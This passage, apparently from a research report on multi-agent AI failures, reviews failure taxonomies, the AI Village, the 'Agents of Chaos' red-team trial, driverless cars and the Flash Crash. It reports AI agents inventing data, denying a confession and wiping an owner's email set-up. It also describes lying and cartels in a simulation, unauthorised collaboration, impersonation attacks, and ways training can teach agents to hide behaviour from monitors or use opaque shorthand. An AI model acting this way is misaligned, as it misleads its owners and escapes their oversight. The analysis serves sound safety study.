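|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | Unclear instructions or badly defined roles |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 37% | Agents ignore one another, withhold information or don't ask when something is unclear |
| Verification | 21% | Agents stop too early or don't check the result properly |

These are shares of failures, not of all runs, so they can rise while a system improves. Suppose a team fails in 50 of 100 runs, and 37% of those failures, or about 18, arise between agents. If a newer team fails in 10 of 100 runs, and 6 of those failures arise between agents, the share rises to 60% but the rate falls from about 18 to 6 in 100 runs.

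Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a small software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25% to 34%. Sending work back through the team until a senior agent approved it raised the rate to 41%.

All these rates are out of date because the traces come from models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which are far weaker than current ones. The list of failures has stayed more relevant than the percentages, but it is more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that a builder can't tell from a system's design alone which of the fourteen failures is most likely.

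### How much of the misalignment was between agents

In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined the MAST data for cases where one agent had misjudged what another knew, believed or was supposed to do. They began with 423 traces that had an inter-agent label. In 258 of them (61%), an assistant was solving mathematics problems with a partner that only ran its code. Such a partner has no beliefs to misjudge, so they set these traces aside as tool problems. They had examined only eight of the 258 closely, but all eight fitted that description.

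Of 242 further traces from other frameworks, some of them from outside the first set, only 39 (16%) contained both a clear mistake about a partner and enough evidence to say what the agent should have done instead.

Even some of the 39 are debatable. In one, a coding agent wrote a schedule with a clock time in a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23, and the testing agent tried out the schedule without checking its format. Ishfaq and Melo treat this as a failure to consider what the coding agent believed, but it could equally be an ordinary coding error that the testing agent missed.

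Other traces pointed to causes outside the agents. In one ChatDev run, the programming agent ignored the user's request for a program that worked through typed commands, but a setting in the framework had required it to design a graphical interface. Ishfaq and Melo found all 13 of the ChatDev traces they examined ambiguous, often because a framework setting could explain what looked like an agent's failure to listen.

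Ishfaq and Melo were looking for something narrower than miscoordination, since an agent can ignore a message without misjudging its sender, so the 16% doesn't estimate how much miscoordination the data contains. Their work does show that "inter-agent" often meant only that the failure happened in a system with more than one component. The proportion also varied widely by model. Within one framework, 28 of 53 GPT-4o traces contained a clear mistake about a partner, while none of the 86 CodeLlama traces did. CodeLlama isn't necessarily the better partner, because many of its traces were full of repeated prompts and circular exchanges, and it may have failed before any question of coordination arose.

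Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on the 39 cases. The training changed the model so little that its answers to new questions stayed exactly the same. The attempt is therefore not evidence for or against such training.

### The AI Village

Annotated runs usually last minutes or hours, but the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, has kept agents from several companies running for more than a year. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and the agents share a group chat. The organisers set open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or running an online shop.

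Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the AI Village's first nine months, in which 19 models pursued 16 goals. The group failure that wasted the most time began when OpenAI's o3, while working on a public event, invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours.

A single agent made the error of inventing the list, and o3 made similar errors on its own. The group then failed by believing in the list, since any agent could have asked to see it before relying on it. The agents agreed too easily, but their actions did not clash, so the failure is closer to the conformity bias that Reid and colleagues describe than to two drivers choosing different sides of the road.

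*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's outside account of the Village after it had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. The agents wrote welcome guides but didn't point newcomers to them, and they recorded lessons that others later had to learn again. Being able to search the Village's history didn't lead them to use what it contained. This is the Village's nearest equivalent to the double order, because agents repeated work they could have avoided by checking the shared record.

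Part of the cause is each agent's memory. An agent has to summarise its notes when they grow too long, and Kozobarich found that these summaries preserve conclusions better than doubts. "I think I checked the document" can become "I checked the document". This would also happen to an agent working alone, but in a group, other agents may rely on the mistaken note.

Agents can also talk one another out of correct beliefs. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one of them, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the time-stamped log, but several others could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

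Sharing information sometimes helped individual agents. In a contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced in a group chat which games they were beating. Others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without the chat, agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first.

Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, a single agent working on one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole Village. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams made almost no difference on average, though so few trials are weak evidence. Tekofsky also notes that the Village has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. Observers therefore can't tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history.

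Results from different years are hard to compare for a similar reason. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* describes a second charity fundraiser in 2026. The agents produced better work than in 2025, including several websites and a promotional video, but raised less money. People could no longer join the chat to help them, and a fundraiser run by AI was less novel. The amount raised therefore doesn't show whether the agents had become better or worse at working together.

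### Two weeks in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a field trial in which twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts and lasting memories, could run commands on their own machines, and shared chat channels with people and with one another. The study deliberately let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the software's security advice.

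Most of the serious failures involved one agent and one person, and adding or removing other agents would have made no difference. For example, an agent asked to delete a secret email wiped its owner's email set-up, but the email stayed in the mailbox.

A few cases did depend on several agents. In one, an agent called Flux read its own earlier messages in a shared channel and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Another agent, Ash, correctly diagnosed the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux worked it out after about six minutes. Flux made the immediate error, but it could only happen in a channel where agents talk to one another.

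In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the email. However, they checked it by asking the chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the warning had been true, and then took their agreement with each other as confirmation. A second check helps only if it can fail independently of the first. If each check has a 10% chance of missing an impostor, two independent checks both miss one 1% of the time, but the figure stays at 10% if both rely on the same account.

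The study also recorded successful coordination. Doug tried to teach Mira to download research papers, but when Mira tried, the website required a test meant to keep out automated visitors. Doug had downloaded the same paper earlier that day without meeting the test. The two agents compared their set-ups, and Mira found that one of Doug's alternative links worked. Later, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they read each other's summaries, they agreed to refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues couldn't find the new policy in Mira's stored memory, so the agreement may not have outlasted the conversation.

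Two agents, Ash and Flux, kept answering each other's messages because a researcher had told each of them to reply with a thought and a further question. The task was pointless, but they coordinated well on it, so the loop was not a case of miscoordination, though it looks like one.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide some of the clearest cases of miscoordination, since cars in the same fleet share an interest in getting past one another safely. In the stand-off that Hayler and colleagues' tunnel game is based on, each car kept giving way. That is sensible for either car alone, but if both follow the same rule in the same position, neither has a reason to move first.

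A random delay usually solves this. Suppose each car waits a random whole number of seconds from one to ten, then goes unless the other has started. The two will pick the same number one time in ten, and can then draw again. The cars still need good brakes for the times when both set off together.

In August 2024, people living beside a car park that Waymo used in San Francisco complained that its driverless cars were honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, which helps to prevent small collisions on ordinary streets. In a car park full of manoeuvring Waymos, the cars kept triggering one another's horns. The company fixed the problem with a software update. No car had malfunctioned, and a test of one car among human drivers would probably not have revealed the problem.

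Self-driving cars can also block a street for reasons other than a coordination failure. In June 2022, cars belonging to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, stopped and blocked a road in the middle of San Francisco because they had all lost contact with a company server. Better communication between the cars might have helped them clear the street afterwards, but it would not have prevented the stoppage.

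### The Flash Crash

All of these failures did fairly little damage. The standard example of automated systems interacting badly at high speed and causing heavy financial losses is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, it began in an already nervous market when a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts tracked an index of 500 big American companies. The crash then developed in several steps:

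1. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one period of 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
3. All this trading counted towards the volume, so the selling program sped up.
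4. As prices fell, many other automated traders stopped or cut back, which left few buyers.

A safety mechanism then paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the contracts' price began to recover, but share prices kept falling for a little longer. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their recent values.

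The Flash Crash is only partly a case of miscoordination. Almost every trader would have preferred an orderly market, and none could have predicted the collapse from their own program alone. But the programs served different owners, and in each trade a better price for one side was worse for the other. Traders who stopped buying did so to protect their own money, not because they misunderstood a partner. Most of this is conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definitions, and a feedback loop made it worse.

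A team with a shared goal could have prevented the problem by announcing the sale in advance, but traders in a market who knew that $4.1 billion of contracts were about to go on sale would have had a reason to sell first. The five-second pause applied to all traders at once, whether or not they were willing to cooperate.

### What a catastrophe would require

A double order of bearings can't become a catastrophe, because the firm can send the extras back. Miscoordination could cause a catastrophe only if the agents controlled something in which a mismatch does grave harm, and if that harm either happened before people could step in or couldn't be reversed.

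Two agents in a hospital might each control a backup generator. If starting both at once would damage the wiring, each agent might hold back when the mains fail, expecting the other to start. The agents share a goal, and the failure is as simple as two drivers giving way to each other at a junction, but patients on ventilators could die within minutes.

A disaster across a whole region would require many such failures at once. If each of a region's ten hospitals had agents with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a power cut, and the failures were independent, the chance that all ten failed at once would be one in 10³⁰. If all ten used the same model and instructions, and the same unusual situation confused every copy, that chance could be close to one in a thousand. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*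 (August 2026) that AI companies underestimate correlated failures. Anderson is mainly concerned with agents that turn to harmful goals together, but the same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes.

None of the records described here shows a catastrophe caused by miscoordination among AI agents. The Flash Crash had the speed and scale of one, but people could reverse much of the damage, and the traders didn't share a goal. The Village lost hours of work, and the honking cars disturbed their neighbours' sleep.

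That is only moderately reassuring, because the agents in the Village and in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory controlled nothing that lives depended on. Their records give little evidence of how often agents would fail in a hospital or a power network, where designers would presumably add more safeguards but mistakes would do far more harm.

### When better coordination becomes a risk

Anderson explains why training agents to work together better, the obvious response to miscoordination, could create a different danger. The essay followed several incidents in which agents from leading AI companies worked together in ways nobody had authorised.

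AI companies already train models to work as *subagents*, which carry out parts of a job for a coordinating agent. OpenAI believes that this training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents. Deference can prevent miscoordination. If one buying agent always accepted the other's plan, the other would only need to announce its plan to prevent the double order. But an agent that readily accepts another agent's plan may also accept a harmful one, or abandon its own task for whatever the group is doing.

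Deference also makes a group less likely to catch mistakes. Suppose five agents see the same false claim, such as that a contact list exists, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that it is false. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, if they all check independently, but only 30% if four of them trust the first without checking.

Other kinds of training have different side effects. One solution to credit assignment is to reward each agent for its estimated contribution to the team's result. Anderson expects this to encourage agents to exaggerate their work or hide it so that others can't take credit for it. Competitive training can make agents harder to exploit but more ruthless. In a simulated contest between businesses, Claude models lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents.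 The company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

Adding a second model to punish bad behaviour during training may not stop that behaviour. If the behaviour still earns a reward whenever it goes unnoticed, training rewards agents for hiding it better. Tight limits on message length during training could also lead agents to develop shorthand that people can't follow.

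A developer could try to train agents to defer only on some questions, so that they accept a colleague's decision about *who* orders the bearings, for example, but judge for themselves *whether* anyone should. That would address much of ordinary miscoordination while letting agents keep their own judgement about the goal. However, the line is not always clear, since an agent told to wait its turn while others do something harmful has deferred only about timing. Anderson thinks the field is far from understanding how to balance these aims, and recommends monitoring agents with different models, preferably from another model family.

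### Selective reports, missing totals and disputed causes

People publish records of events they find interesting, which makes failures look more common than they are. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures were possible, which takes only one example, and they state that they did not try to estimate rates. Researchers tried many attacks, and the study did not document every one that failed. Several people failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. Tekofsky similarly describes the Village's events as "existence proofs". Companies have an incentive not to publish failures that would embarrass them, so the overall bias could go either way.

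*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops and exhausted budgets. Even a complete list of failures is hard to interpret without the number of successes, because 63 incidents would be far more worrying among a hundred systems than among a million.

Leaving out successes also makes it harder to identify causes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures using only runs in which the agents reached a wrong answer. Suppose an agent ignored another agent's message in 40% of those runs. Ignored messages would probably not explain the wrong answers if they also occurred in 40% of correct runs, but they would be a much more likely cause if they occurred in only 5%. A firm that keeps logs of its agents should therefore label a sample of ordinary successful days as well as the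 bad ones.

Research on agent failures also gives coordination fairly little attention. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on the limits of language-model agents and found only two mainly about coordination between agents. They still concluded that coordination overhead often cancels out the benefits of teamwork.

Experts can disagree about causes for years, even when the data is excellent. The regulators' account of the Flash Crash centred on one large sale. In 2015, the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed. Anderson notes that many details of the 2026 incidents are still unclear and that outside investigations continue.

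Even the basic facts of a case can change between versions of a paper. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that the exchange between Ash and Flux lasted "at least nine days" and ended only when the owner intervened. According to the revised version, it lasted about an hour and the agents stopped it themselves, which reverses what the case suggests about their ability to stop. The revised version also links its cases to the raw logs, so readers can check the accounts.
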